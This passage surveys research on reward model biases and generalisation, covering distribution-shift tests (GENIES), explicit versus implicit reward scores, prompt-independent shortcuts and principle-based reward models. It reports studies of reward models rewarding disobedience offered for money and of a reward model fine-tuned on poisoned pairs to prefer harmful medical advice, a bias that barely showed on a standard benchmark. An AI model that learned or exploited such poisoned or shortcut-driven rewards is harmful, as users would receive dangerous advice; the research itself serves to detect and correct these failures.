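Rewriting experiments can test only features that someone already suspects. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, had a language model propose and refine possible biases. They found that a leading open reward model, Skywork-V2-8B, often favoured answers with redundant spacing or made-up content. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generated explanations for another model's scores on 50 pairs of answers and identified possible biases towards redundant elaboration, prestigious-sounding language and uncertainty expressed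 in numbers.

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) searched the preference data instead. Using sparse autoencoders on seven datasets, including PRISM and Community Alignment, they found understandable features that predicted people's choices. With about four features active per pair, these predictions achieved 67% of a reward model's improvement over guessing. Most of the preferences were specific to one dataset. In Community Alignment, for example, emphasising sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 percentage points. Three quarters of the raters described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning, and the examples suggest that they disliked the topic because it was irrelevant to their questions. A reward model could learn to penalise sustainability even in answers to questions about the environment.

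Movva and colleagues also showed that changing the judgements changes what a reward model learns. Users of LMArena, a site for comparing chatbots, tended to vote against refusals, even when the other answer was toxic. Reversing 1,000 of these votes raised a reward model's accuracy on the safety questions in the RewardBench 2 benchmark from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would give 25%).

Some of a reward model's biases come from the language model it is built on. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared ten open reward models in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. Those built on Llama gave higher scores to words about agency, such as personal achievement, while those built on Google's Gemma gave higher scores to words about connection with other people. Training on more preference pairs generally narrowed the gap. But in one pair of reward models, whose design preserves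 more of the original language model, a large gap remained after training on more than 630,000 preferences. A developer who searched only the preference data would not find the source of such a bias.

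## Testing reward models on cases unlike their training data

The tests of the retrained reward models used held-out pairs from the same collections of conversations as the training data. But developers also rely on reward models for subjects and tasks that no preference pair covered, including work that people can't judge reliably. To study how well they perform in such cases, researchers train a reward model on one dataset (the source) and test it on another (the target). The change from source to target is called a distribution shift.

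Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) established this design in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, using 69 distribution shifts. Their long-term concern is that AI systems will do work too advanced for people to check, so nobody could directly measure a reward model's accuracy on it. As a stand-in for such work, they measured transfer to targets with known answers.

### Extreme and probing shifts

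The team built its main reward model on LLaMA-30B, a language model from Meta. For each shift, they fine-tuned the model on about 650 source pairs, then tested whether it scored the better answer higher in each target pair.

The team calls a shift extreme when the target is very different from the source but isn't designed to trigger any particular mistake. Sometimes the subject changes, from Python programming to American history or from cooking to maths. Other targets are in Spanish, have words separated by commas, or use a version of Python with altered rules. Some shifts go from easy questions to hard ones, or from poor answers to good ones. In one, each source pair has a program with one bug and a program with at least four, and the target pairs contain better programs.

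A probing shift is a change between training and test data that checks whether a reward model has learned a specific wrong rule. In one, the better answer is always the shorter one in the training data and always the longer one in the test data. Others check whether the reward model gives higher scores to answers that flatter the user, repeat popular misconceptions or contain typical human reasoning errors.

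ChatGPT wrote all or part of most of the datasets. A student who checked samples from seven of them agreed with 93.8% of the labels, but also found faults, including a programming example whose comments marked the bugs.

### Measuring what transfers

A model that has read little Spanish will judge Spanish answers badly however well its training transfers. To allow for such differences in ability, Clymer and colleagues divide accuracy by an estimate of what the model could achieve:

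elicitation = S / T

S is the accuracy on the target after training on the source. T is the same language model's accuracy on the target when trained on target data instead, with the best method the team tried. If the target pairs contained a giveaway, the team used a cleaned version of them to estimate T.

After training on Python problems, LLaMA-30B chose the better answer for 84% of the history questions. Training on history gave about 97%, so elicitation was 0.84 / 0.97 ≈ 87%. This figure overstates how close the result is to perfect, because guessing would give an elicitation of 52%. Training on the Python pairs produced about 73% of the improvement over guessing that training on the history pairs did.

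A second measure subtracts what the language model could do before any preference training:

differential elicitation = (S − Z) / T

Z is the accuracy of a baseline that always picks the more predictable answer. It measures predictability by the original language model's average log probability per token, so it needs no source data. If the baseline scores 80% on a target, a reward model that also scores 80% has a differential elicitation of 0.

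### From Python to history, and the $100 offer

Several extreme shifts gave results as strong as those for the shift from Python to history. Training on ordinary Python gave 96% elicitation on the altered version, and training on easy visual puzzles gave 75% on much harder ones. These results could mean that the reward model had learned to recognise whether an answer follows its instruction.

The probing shifts contradict this. In one target, the prompts offered money or other rewards for disobeying. A simplified example asks for an animal that barks, forbids answering in capital letters, and mentions that an answer in capitals would earn $100. Clymer and colleagues report that a reward model trained on a broad mix of instructions and exam questions preferred blatantly disobedient answers, but its accuracy works out at about 50% from their averages, which suggests it was closer to indifferent.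 A model trained on maths scored 46%. Both are still serious failures, because a model trained on prompts of this kind scored 92%.

The next table shows how reward models trained on narrow subjects did on probing targets. The elicitation figures are derived from the accuracies in the paper.

| Source | Target | Accuracy | Baseline accuracy | Elicitation | Differential elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
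| Maths | Rewards for disobeying | 46% | 48% | 50% | −3% |
| American history | Requests for an unhelpful answer | 12% | 14% | 12% | −1% |
| Python | Requests for a wrong answer | 42% | 18% | 45% | +25% |
| Python | Popular misconceptions | 59% | 41% | 63% | +19% |
| Visual puzzles | Trick questions | 13% | 37% | 13% | −24% |
| Visual puzzles | Repeating a user's mistake | 94% | 52% | 98% | +44% |

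The model trained on Python, which had judged history questions well, did worse than chance when the instruction asked for a wrong answer. It kept choosing accurate answers, as it would if it followed a rule like "prefer the correct answer". The probe in the last row did not expose a failure.

The +25% score on requests for a wrong answer also shows a weakness in differential elicitation. The baseline was right so rarely on these requests that guessing would have scored about +34%.

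The length shift is the closest to the hypothetical training set in which better answers are always long, except that here they were always short. The reward model's accuracy on the target was close to zero, so it had learned to choose the shorter answer and kept doing so when that answer was worse. The team then replaced some of the source pairs with target pairs. Even when these made up 10% of the training data and training loss fell almost to zero, the model still misjudged new pairs by length. It had probably memorised the exceptions, as Verhoeven and colleagues later found with short winners. But for the shift about repeating a user's mistake, six target pairs out of 650 were enough to change the result completely.

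### A preference for predictable text

The baseline in these experiments always picks the answer with the lower perplexity, meaning the one a language model predicts better. Across the shifts, the reward model's accuracy correlated with the baseline's (0.7) but hardly at all with the estimate of what the model could achieve. The two also made similar mistakes. The reward model picked the more predictable answer, as the baseline does, on 70% of target pairs, but picked the answer that followed the instruction on only 66%.

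The model may have learned from the source pairs to use predictability as a shortcut. Wrong answers can be odd in many ways, so the more predictable answer is often the better one. This was true of 78% of source pairs for the extreme shifts and 67% for the probing shifts. If the model did learn this shortcut, a reward model should repeat more of the baseline's mistakes after training on sources where the more predictable answer was more often the better one. Clymer and colleagues found only a weak relation of this kind (0.2).

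They also trained on sources where the more predictable answer was usually wrong. If the model had been learning the shortcut from its training pairs, it should have learned to prefer less predictable answers here, and done worst where the baseline did best. Instead, the correlation with the baseline disappeared. This test isn't conclusive, because these sources were narrow and often repeated the same words, which may have given the model an easier cue.

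The team prefers the explanation that fine-tuning more readily picks up features common in pretraining text, such as a helpful or agreeable persona. These features tend to make an answer predictable, so the reward model and the baseline would agree even if the reward model did not use predictability. The team calls its evidence for this weak.

Later studies have retested parts of this finding, with mixed results. In *Rectify Evaluation Preference* (2025), three language models acting as critics more often judged a maths solution to be wrong when its text was less predictable to them. In *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), the correlation between a judge model's preferences and the difference in perplexity between answers was only about −0.3 to −0.4. The judge also favoured English answers over Chinese ones more than perplexity could explain. Both studies used language models that give their judgements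 in words, so they are only indirect evidence about reward models.

The pretraining explanation now has better support. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* finds that the gap between Llama and Gemma reward models already appears in the language models they were built on. In all 21 comparisons between the two families, the Llama models gave relatively more probability to "Freedom" and the Gemma models to "Love" when asked for the greatest thing ever in one word. But the study is about which values a reward model favours, and doesn't test why training on one subject transfers to another.

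### Larger models and other training methods

Clymer and colleagues repeated the experiments on models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. Larger models did better on the extreme shifts and beat the baseline by a wider margin, so a developer who tested only these shifts would have concluded that generalisation improves with size. But on the probing shifts, size made no difference on average. Larger reward models also shared more of the baseline's mistakes, whereas we would expect them to share fewer if their preference for predictable text weakened with size.

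The accuracy of smaller models predicted which shifts would be difficult for the largest. Across the 69 shifts, the 30-billion-parameter model's accuracy had a correlation of 0.74 with that of the 3-billion-parameter model and 0.95 with that of the 13-billion-parameter model. This would let researchers test remedies with less compute, although the models differ in size by only a factor of ten.

The team then chose 15 difficult and varied shifts as a benchmark, also called GENIES, and compared seven methods of adapting the language model. Three of the methods are familiar. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the method used for the results so far, trains a small set of added weights. Prompt tuning trains only some numbers placed before the prompt, and few-shot classification puts five source examples in the prompt.

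The other four look for a direction in the model's internal states. Mass mean shift, for example, subtracts the average state for the worse answers from the average for the better ones, much as Fein and colleagues later did with short and long answers. It then scores a new answer by how far its state points in the resulting direction.

| Method | Accuracy when trained on the target itself | Average differential elicitation on GENIES |
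|---|---|---|
| Mass mean shift | 86% | 12% |
| Linear artificial tomography (better of two prompts) | 84% | 9% |
| Contrastive representation arithmetic | 85% | 9% |
| Contrast consistent search | 53% | 4% |
| LoRA | 94% | 4% |
| Few-shot classification | 61% | 1% |
| Prompt tuning | 84% | −1% |
| Guessing | 50% | −1% |

LoRA was the best method by a clear margin when training and test data matched, but it scored only 5 points above chance on the distribution shifts. A developer who chose a method by its accuracy on held-out data would have chosen LoRA. Mass mean shift transferred best, but it fell short of the 48% an ideal method would have scored, and it was close to chance or worse on 6 of the 15 shifts. No method was consistently better than the others.

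### Changing the question or the answer

When the subject changes from Python to history, both the prompts and the answers become unfamiliar. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, changed them separately. They tested a small reward model on English texts, each with two summaries that people had compared, and translated the texts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German.

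They measured accuracy and calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when it gives its choice a probability of 0.8. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

| Text to summarise | Summaries | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
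| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the summaries reduced accuracy more than three times as much as translating the text did, and it made the model overconfident. Machine translation may have caused some of the drop in accuracy by blurring the differences between two summaries.

In a second experiment, the team inserted, deleted or replaced words at random, raising the probability of these edits in steps. As the summaries became less like the training data, accuracy at first fell faster than confidence, so calibration was worst for moderately unusual summaries. With badly scrambled summaries, confidence fell as well, and calibration was better than on the original data. A model with low accuracy and low confidence is well calibrated but useless as a judge. LeVine and colleagues caution that the human judgements may not hold for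 heavily scrambled summaries and that random edits don't represent any real shift.

The reward model's accuracy fell less than expected even when every word of the original text was random. A summary can't be faithful to a random string of words, so the reward model must have been scoring the summaries largely on their own qualities, such as fluency. This is a reason to be careful about the apparent robustness to new prompts, since a reward model that barely uses the prompt will hardly be affected when the prompt changes.

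The reward model's raw scores were somewhat useful for detecting a shift. A measure based on them ranked a pair with translated summaries as more unusual than an ordinary pair 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This fell to 63% when only the text being summarised was in another language. These results come from one small model and one task. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) also separates these two kinds of shift, using models with 2 and 7 billion parameters, but mainly to compare ways of computing a score.

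### New prompts and current reward models

LLaMA-30B dates from early 2023, and today's reward models train on far more preference data. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built RewardBench 2, a widely used test of these models, from 1,865 prompts. About 70% are previously unreleased questions that people had asked chatbots. Earlier benchmarks mostly reused prompts from public tests, so a reward model might already have been trained on them.

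RewardBench 2 tests reward models on factual accuracy, precise instructions, maths, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several equally good answers. In most of these categories, the model must give its highest score to the one correct answer out of four, so random guessing would score 25%. Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench. The best, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 84.1%, but scored only 66.3% on precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u".

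The new prompts make memorisation a less likely explanation for a high score. Malik and colleagues checked them for overlap with twenty common benchmarks, though a reward model's training data could still contain prompts with the same meaning. The shift from training to test also isn't controlled, because each reward model trained on a different collection and nobody can say how much the test differed from it.

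The team also tested how well RewardBench 2 scores predict a reward model's usefulness. When 113 reward models each picked the best of 16 answers to problems in maths, programming and other subjects, their results correlated at 0.87 with their scores. The scores predicted results in reinforcement learning much less well. Reward models scoring from 49.8% to 68.5% produced about equally good language models. Some of the highest scorers hardly improved the language model, because they were built on a different model from the one being trained. Performance also dropped when the reward model had been trained on prompts from a different source than those used in reinforcement learning. So prompt shift can matter in practice, even though translating the prompts made little difference to LeVine and colleagues' model.

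In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 models with 8 billion parameters. They used three public datasets of judgements about helpfulness and three about harmlessness, training each reward model on one dataset and testing it on the other two in the same group. The training labels came from a smaller reward model, to imitate a future in which people supervise systems more capable than themselves.

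On new pairs from the source dataset, models trained in the ordinary way came within about 1 point of the ceiling set by training on the correct labels. On the other datasets they fell 6.4 points short, and correcting the imperfect labels would have closed only about 1.2 points of that gap. The results also varied with the target dataset. A Llama model trained on one helpfulness dataset beat the small model that supplied its training labels by 5.8 points on a second dataset, but by only 0.6 points on a third.

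Le and colleagues suspected that fine-tuning pulls the model's internal states towards features specific to the source dataset. They added a penalty for moving those states away from the pretrained model's, which raised the 0.6 figure to 4.4 and reduced the average shortfall on other datasets to 5.5 points. This fits the GENIES result that methods which read existing internal states transferred better than LoRA. The penalty did not fully solve the problem, since one Qwen model still did worse than its small teacher on one target. Staying close to the pretrained model might also preserve the value biases that reward models inherit from it.

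The datasets differ in prompts, answers, raters and instructions to raters all at once, so some of the shortfall may not be a failure of generalisation. If the raters for two datasets used different criteria, the scores of a reward model that had learned the source raters' criteria perfectly would still not match the target raters' judgements.

Transfer to distant subjects can also be small in current systems. In *RM-OPD* (2026), a reward model trained on three specialist domains chose the better answer in 61.0% of ordinary chat comparisons, up from 59.4% before that training. Nearly all of that accuracy was there before the specialist training, so reporting only the 61.0% could make the transfer look larger than it was. Differential elicitation corrects for the same problem.

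### From easy cases to hard ones

The most useful kind of transfer for supervising advanced systems would be from cases people can judge to cases they can't. In GENIES, LLaMA-30B transferred moderately well from easy to hard visual puzzles, but on the shift from easy to hard programming it did slightly worse than the baseline that picks the more predictable answer.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, found stronger transfer in mathematics. The MATH dataset sorts competition problems into five levels. The team trained reward models on solutions to problems from levels 1 to 3, with labels for whether each step was correct, then used them to choose among solutions to problems from all five levels. They reasoned that checking a solution is easier than writing one, so a judge may remain reliable on problems it couldn't solve. The reward models clearly improved results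 on levels 4 and 5. A 34-billion-parameter model reached 52.5% on a test set of all levels when a reward model chose among 1,024 attempts at each problem. Majority voting over 256 attempts gave 46.0%, though some of the difference may come from the extra attempts.

This may have worked because harder competition problems contain many of the same kinds of step as easier ones. Other reward models that check solutions step by step have done worse as the problems get harder. In *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025), the 7-billion-parameter Skywork model scored 70.8 on school problems, 53.6 on MATH and between 21 and 23 on two sets of Olympiad-level problems. A much smaller model trained only on MATH matched it on the Olympiad-level problems, so training data matter as well as model size.

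It is also unclear whether tasks that are hard for people are hard for models. Clymer and colleagues defined difficulty by how many English speakers could judge the task. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025), Kordi, Nayak and colleagues instead estimated each question's difficulty from the results of thousands of language models. These estimates had little relation to school grade, expert ratings or most other human measures. A test that goes from easy to hard by human standards may therefore contain many targets that are not hard for the model.

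Kordi and colleagues sorted each of six datasets into ten levels, using a new measure of how hard problems are for models, and fine-tuned language models on one level at a time. Transfer was best between neighbouring levels and weakened as the gap grew, until some models did worse than before fine-tuning. These models answered questions, and reward models may be more robust because checking an answer is easier than solving the problem. Nobody has yet repeated Sun and colleagues' experiment with this measure, so the Sun result is better evidence about problems that are hard for people than about those that are hard for models.

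### What a distant subject can't rule out

These later studies have retested transfer between datasets and from easy to hard cases, and part of the finding about predictable text, but none repeats the 69 shifts or the $100 test on a current reward model. Researchers have also continued to test whether reward models have learned particular wrong rules, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did for length, jargon and flattery in their rewriting experiments. In *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026), paraphrasing an answer or adding a safety warning or an endorsement to it could reverse the preferences of the Skywork model that leads RewardBench 2. A reward model can therefore be highly accurate on new prompts and still be sensitive to superficial changes, as LLaMA-30B was.

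Good accuracy on a subject far from the training data is evidence against memorisation, but not against a shortcut that also works on that subject. Suppose that in 80% of the pairs in a history test, the better answer is also the more predictable one. Here are two imaginary reward models.

| Pairs in the invented history test | Model that follows only predictability | Model that follows the principle but makes mistakes |
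|---|---|---|
| Better answer is more predictable (80% of pairs) | 100% correct | 80% correct |
| Better answer is less predictable (20% of pairs) | 0% correct | 80% correct |
| All pairs | 80% correct | 80% correct |

The two models have the same accuracy and the same elicitation. The baseline also scores 80%, so both models have a differential elicitation of 0, which fails to show that the second model has learned the principle. Separate results for the two kinds of pair are needed to tell the models apart.

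A harmful rule can also transfer between subjects. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) fine-tuned the leading Skywork model on 1,000 pairs of medical answers labelled to favour plausible but harmful advice. They matched the answers in each pair for length and hedging, and used a different language model to write the test pairs so that the reward model couldn't rely on one writer's style. Before this training, the reward model never preferred the harmful answer. Afterwards, it preferred the harmful answer in an average of 86% of pairs across seven other subjects, including law, sports and home repairs. When the training pairs contained financial advice instead, the figure was 97%. A control model that learned to prefer politer medical answers chose harmful advice in fewer than 10% of the test pairs.

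By the usual standard, this is excellent transfer to distant subjects. It barely showed on RewardBench 2, where the overall scores of the two harmful models fell by only about 5 points. The medical model still scored 85.3% on the safety questions. Those questions mostly test whether an answer rightly refuses or complies with a request, so a model could do well on them and still prefer dangerous advice about medicine or wiring.

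Some newer benchmarks concentrate on pairs in which a shortcut favours the worse answer. To build one, *BiasReducer* (2026) searched 140,000 human votes on chatbot answers for cases in which people had rejected the longer or more heavily formatted answer. It left the answers unedited, which avoids the artificial style of generated pairs. But a reward model that always chose the shorter, plainer answer would get a nearly perfect score on such a test. To detect that rule, developers also need pairs in which the longer answer is better, and they need to report the two results separately.

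## Comparing reward models that compute scores in different ways

Two reward models can share the same training pairs, base language model and training penalty and still disagree about new cases, because they compute their scores differently. Researchers can study this effect by changing only the scoring method. Public rankings of reward models can't isolate it, since the ranked models also differ in size and training data. But a controlled comparison is only relative, so it can show that one model depends more on wording than another without showing that either has learned the intended principle.

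### Explicit and implicit scores

An explicit reward model is the usual kind. A language model turns a prompt x and an answer y into a list of numbers h(x, y), its internal representation of the two together. An added layer multiplies each number by a weight and sums the results. If u is the list of weights, the score is

r(x, y) = u · h(x, y)

An implicit reward model has no added layer. It computes a score from the probability that the language model gives to the whole answer:

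r(x, y) = β ln [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the trained model writes y in response to x, and π_ref(y | x) is the probability before preference training. An answer scores above zero if training has made it more likely. The formula inverts Zhao's result on reinforcement learning to recover the score from the change in an answer's probability. It leaves out the rescaling, which affects both answers to a prompt equally and so cancels out when they are compared.

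Direct preference optimisation puts these implicit scores into the Bradley–Terry formula and trains the language model on the result. If β is 0.5 and training has tripled the probability of answer A and halved that of answer B, their scores are 0.55 and −0.35, and the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is about 0.71. A developer who uses this method gets a reward model without training a separate one, and some developers use it to judge answers for further rounds of training.

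*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* compared the two kinds of score on Gemma and Mistral models, in five settings with a distribution shift. In three of them, the team trained on one collection of judgements and tested on five others. In the fourth, only the prompts changed, from Reddit posts to news articles. In the fifth, only the answers changed, because a different language model had written them.

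On held-out pairs from the training source, the explicit model was ahead in 52% of comparisons, effectively a tie. On pairs from other collections, it was ahead in more than 90%. Across the five shifted settings, the implicit models' accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at most. These gaps are small, but they can affect the model a developer trains. The team used each kind of score to choose training pairs for two more rounds of preference training on a small Gemma model. The model's win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit score, but only to 11.1% with the implicit score.

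### Why implicit scores depend on wording

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that an implicit reward model can learn to tell correct answers from wrong ones without learning to write correct ones. They therefore reject the explanation that the gap arises because writing a correct answer is often harder than recognising one. An implicit model's score for a correct answer rises only if the language model becomes more likely to write that answer. But the model can score every correct answer above every wrong one by a margin δ even if the total probability of correct answers grows by a factor of at most exp(δ/β). With δ at 1 and β at 0.5, that factor is about 7.4, so a model that began with a one-in-a-billion chance of writing a correct answer could reach that margin and still almost never write one.

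They confirmed this with Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but, as far as anyone knows, hard to find in general. After training on pairs of valid and invalid routes, the implicit model judged 99.3% of new pairs correctly and the explicit model 98.0%. But the implicit model could not produce any valid routes, even for the networks in its training data.

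Razin and colleagues argue instead that implicit scores depend more on the particular tokens in an answer. Their analysis follows what one training step does to the score of an answer outside the training data, assuming that the internal representations stay fixed. For an explicit model, the change is proportional to

h(new answer) · [h(preferred answer) − h(rejected answer)]

The new answer's score rises if its representation is closer to the preferred answer's than to the rejected one's. Language models tend to represent sentences with similar meanings in similar ways, so the score of a paraphrase of the preferred answer usually rises too. This kind of generalisation depends on similarity of meaning more than similarity of wording.

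For an implicit model, the change also depends on which tokens the answers share. Making one token more likely takes probability from the alternatives at that position, including its synonyms. In an invented example, a language model gives each of four one-word answers a probability of 0.25, then trains on a single pair in which "Yes" beats "No". In the explicit model, two numbers represent each answer: (1, 0.2) for "Yes", (−1, 0.2) for "No", (0.9, −0.3) for "Sure" and (−0.8, −0.1) for "Never". The difference between "Yes" and "No" is (2, 0), so training moves the weights in that direction, say to (1, 0). In the implicit model, training multiplies the odds of "Yes" by e, about 2.7, and divides those of "No" by e. With β at 1, the scores are as follows.

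| Answer | In the training pair? | Explicit score | Probability after implicit training | Implicit score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Preferred | 1.0 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| No | Rejected | −1.0 | 0.07 | −1.24 |
| Sure | No | 0.9 | 0.20 | −0.24 |
| Never | No | −0.8 | 0.20 | −0.24 |

Both models have learned the training pair. The explicit model also ranks "Sure" above "Never", but the implicit model gives them the same score, because training lowered both by the same amount.

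Razin and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the training answers are one token long, the representations stay fixed and both kinds of model can fit the training pairs. The implicit model's accuracy on answers made of unseen tokens stays at exactly 50% throughout training, however well the representations capture meaning. The explicit model converges to the direction that separates preferred from rejected training answers by the widest margin, so it eventually ranks a new pair correctly if that direction does. If the representations put "Sure" on the wrong side, the explicit model also fails.

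With longer answers, the result can be worse than a tie. In one experiment, the team wrote four answers agreeing with a statement and four disagreeing, then trained small models to prefer agreement. Both kinds of reward model ranked these answers perfectly, even for new statements. When the team paraphrased the answers, the explicit models still ranked them perfectly, but the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time. The implicit models had learned to prefer the particular agreeing sentences used in training and, in effect, to prefer disagreement when the answers were worded differently.

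The team then used ordinary preference data and six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives average accuracy.

| Training pairs | Test pairs | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Same source | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Same source, answers paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Maths | Same source | 97.1% | 97.2% |
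| Maths | A different set of maths pairs | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The fifth row is the clearest evidence for their explanation. The implicit models were almost perfectly accurate on held-out maths pairs but close to chance on maths from another source, while the explicit models' accuracy did not drop.

In the third row, the implicit models were about 10 points better when the subject changed from chat to maths and code. This seems to contradict the 2024 result, in which the explicit models nearly always did better under a shift. However, the earlier tests stayed within chat, instruction following and summaries, where a new dataset may differ from the old one more in wording than in subject. Razin and colleagues say that other factors must also affect generalisation, but they don't explain the result in the third row. It would therefore be wrong to conclude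 that explicit reward models generalise better in every way.

Further experiments ruled out two other possible causes of the gap. The gap remained when the explicit model scored the representation at every token, and when the implicit model left out the reference probability. A third kind of reward model, which prompts a language model to judge whether an answer is good and uses the probability of "Yes" as the score, behaved like an explicit one.

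### Keeping the ability to write

An explicit model can only generalise as well as its representations allow, and preference training can damage them. The added layer starts with random weights, so early training may distort useful features while it is still adjusting to them. Yang, Ding and colleagues, in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, kept the original layer that predicts the next token and trained it alongside the new one. The combined penalty is

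(1 − α) × preference penalty + α × text penalty

where α sets the balance. In the simplest version, which was also the most reliable, the text penalty is low when the model gives the preferred answer a high probability. The representations must therefore remain good enough for writing text as well as for scoring it. Yang and colleagues tested the method on a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, using held-out pairs and two unfamiliar sets of judgements.

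| Training method | Training pairs | Same source | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40,000 | 68.8% | 70.3% | 69.1% |
| With text penalty | 40,000 | 71.5% | 78.7% | 73.0% |
| Ordinary | 400,000 | 72.1% | 73.4% | 71.2% |
| With text penalty | 400,000 | 73.2% | 79.8% | 73.4% |
| Representations frozen | 400,000 | 63.8% | 66.4% | 69.5% |

On the unfamiliar sets, training on 40,000 pairs with the text penalty worked better than training on ten times as many without it. Averaging the scores of three ordinary reward models came fairly close to the penalty's results, and did slightly better on MT-Bench with the larger training set, but it requires training three models.

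The last row shows that leaving the representations unchanged does not solve the problem, but GENIES found that methods which only read existing representations transferred best. The two studies used different models and tests, and GENIES trained on only about 650 pairs at a time, which gives fine-tuning less to learn from. Le and colleagues' penalty, which limits how much the representations change, is a compromise between leaving them unchanged and fine-tuning without limits.

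### Separating the prompt from the answer

A reward model can also fit its training pairs while ignoring the prompts. Each pair of answers usually appears with only one prompt, so once a model has learned which answer is better in general, training does little to teach it what the prompt asked for. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested a strong 8-billion-parameter reward model by pairing the answers with other prompts from the same dataset. The gaps between the two answers' scores stayed centred on their original values, even though the answers no longer matched the prompts.

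They divide the gap between two answers into two parts:

score gap = prompt-free gap + prompt-related gap

The prompt-free gap shows which answer the model would score higher if the prompt were unknown, and the prompt-related gap is what the prompt adds. To find the prompt-free gap, the method takes the model's score gap under many prompts and finds the single number that, when subtracted from all of them, makes the average predicted preference exactly 50%. The average gives more weight to prompts that were likely to produce those answers. The method can find this number by repeatedly halving the search range, without training another model.

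Suppose the two answers are a long and a short explanation of the Moon's phases, and the three prompts are equally likely. Here are the gaps in favour of the long answer for two invented reward models.

| | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Gap for "explain in detail" (the training prompt) | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Gap for "explain" | 1.5 | 0 |
| Gap for "explain in one sentence" | 0.5 | −2.5 |
| Prompt-free gap | 1.5 | 0 |
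| Prompt-related gap for the training prompt | 1.0 | 2.5 |

Both models give the long answer a probability of 0.92 on the training prompt, so they receive the same training penalty. Only model Q stops preferring the long answer when the user wants one sentence.

Mao and colleagues use the prompt-free gap to choose training pairs. At each step, their method trains on pairs where the gap is small or favours the wrong answer, and saves the rest for later. When the preferred answer was longer in 80% of the training pairs, a model with 1 billion parameters scored 50.6% on the original RewardBench after ordinary training and 55.8% with this method. In another test, they copied half of the data, added a request for the longest or shortest possible answer, and reversed the judgements to match. Ordinary training on this mixture lowered accuracy from 52.0% to 46.4%, because the model learned the reversed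 preferences without connecting them to the added requests. The new method kept accuracy at 51.6%. With ordinary data and an 8-billion-parameter model, it raised the average from 72% to 82%.

The division into two parts assumes that the score is their sum, which Mao and colleagues concede may not suit every reward model. A large prompt-free gap can be justified, as when an answer claims that the Earth's shadow causes the Moon's phases, which is wrong under any of the three prompts. A shortcut can also depend on the prompt, for example if a model favours long answers only to open-ended questions. Some researchers therefore look for biases more generally. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* criticises earlier repairs for targeting one bias at a time or assuming that its effect is linear.

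Reward models can't score well on a newer benchmark, *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026), without using the prompt. Zhou and Li collected four answers to each question in different styles, then had language models write four prompts, each suited to just one of the answers. A reward model that ignored the prompt would rank the answers in the same order every time. For any two answers, that order would be right for one's prompt and wrong for the other's, so the model would score exactly 50%. The best of 24 reward models scored 70.0%. Zhou and Li also tested an explicit and an implicit model built on the same language model. The explicit model scored 62.7% and the implicit one 55.4%. The answers also came from language models, so these figures may not carry over to real users, but they suggest that the prompt has a fairly weak influence on many reward models.

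### Scoring by a written principle

All these reward models must infer what raters valued from their judgements, and what raters value can differ between sources. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *RLBFF* that the most popular comment is the funniest on some internet forums, but usually the most correct on a mathematics forum. Another approach is to state the standard in words.

In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) built a reward model that reads a principle along with the prompt and a list of answers. It writes out its reasoning, then scores and ranks the answers. The team wrote 200 principles about content, structure, tone, logic and style, such as favouring clear and concise language without jargon. They trained on 150 and held back 50 for testing. Four large language models scored and ranked answers under each principle, and an algorithm found the order most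 of them agreed on. The team then trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning on about 4,000 of these rankings, rewarding it for reproducing the agreed order.

The test, RABench, uses the 50 unseen principles with new prompts and includes only rankings that two people both accepted. It contains 1,002 rankings, equivalent to 31,806 pairs.

| Model | Accuracy under unseen principles |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.5% |
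| RewardAnything | 81.9% |
| RewardAnything without written reasoning | 73.9% |
| FsfairX, a conventional reward model | 71.4% |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 71.3% |
| RewardAnything trained and tested without principles | 67.4% |
| RewardAnything with supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning | 62.3% |

The gain of more than 10 points over Qwen3-8B can't come from memorising principles, since none of the 50 was in the training data. Training without principles lowered accuracy, so practice at ranking answers doesn't explain the gain either. But the same people wrote all 200 principles in the same five categories, so the test principles differ from the training ones more in detail than in kind. The same four models also labelled both the training and test data, so some of the improvement may reflect their shared preferences. GPT-4.1 was one of the four, which probably raised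 its own score.

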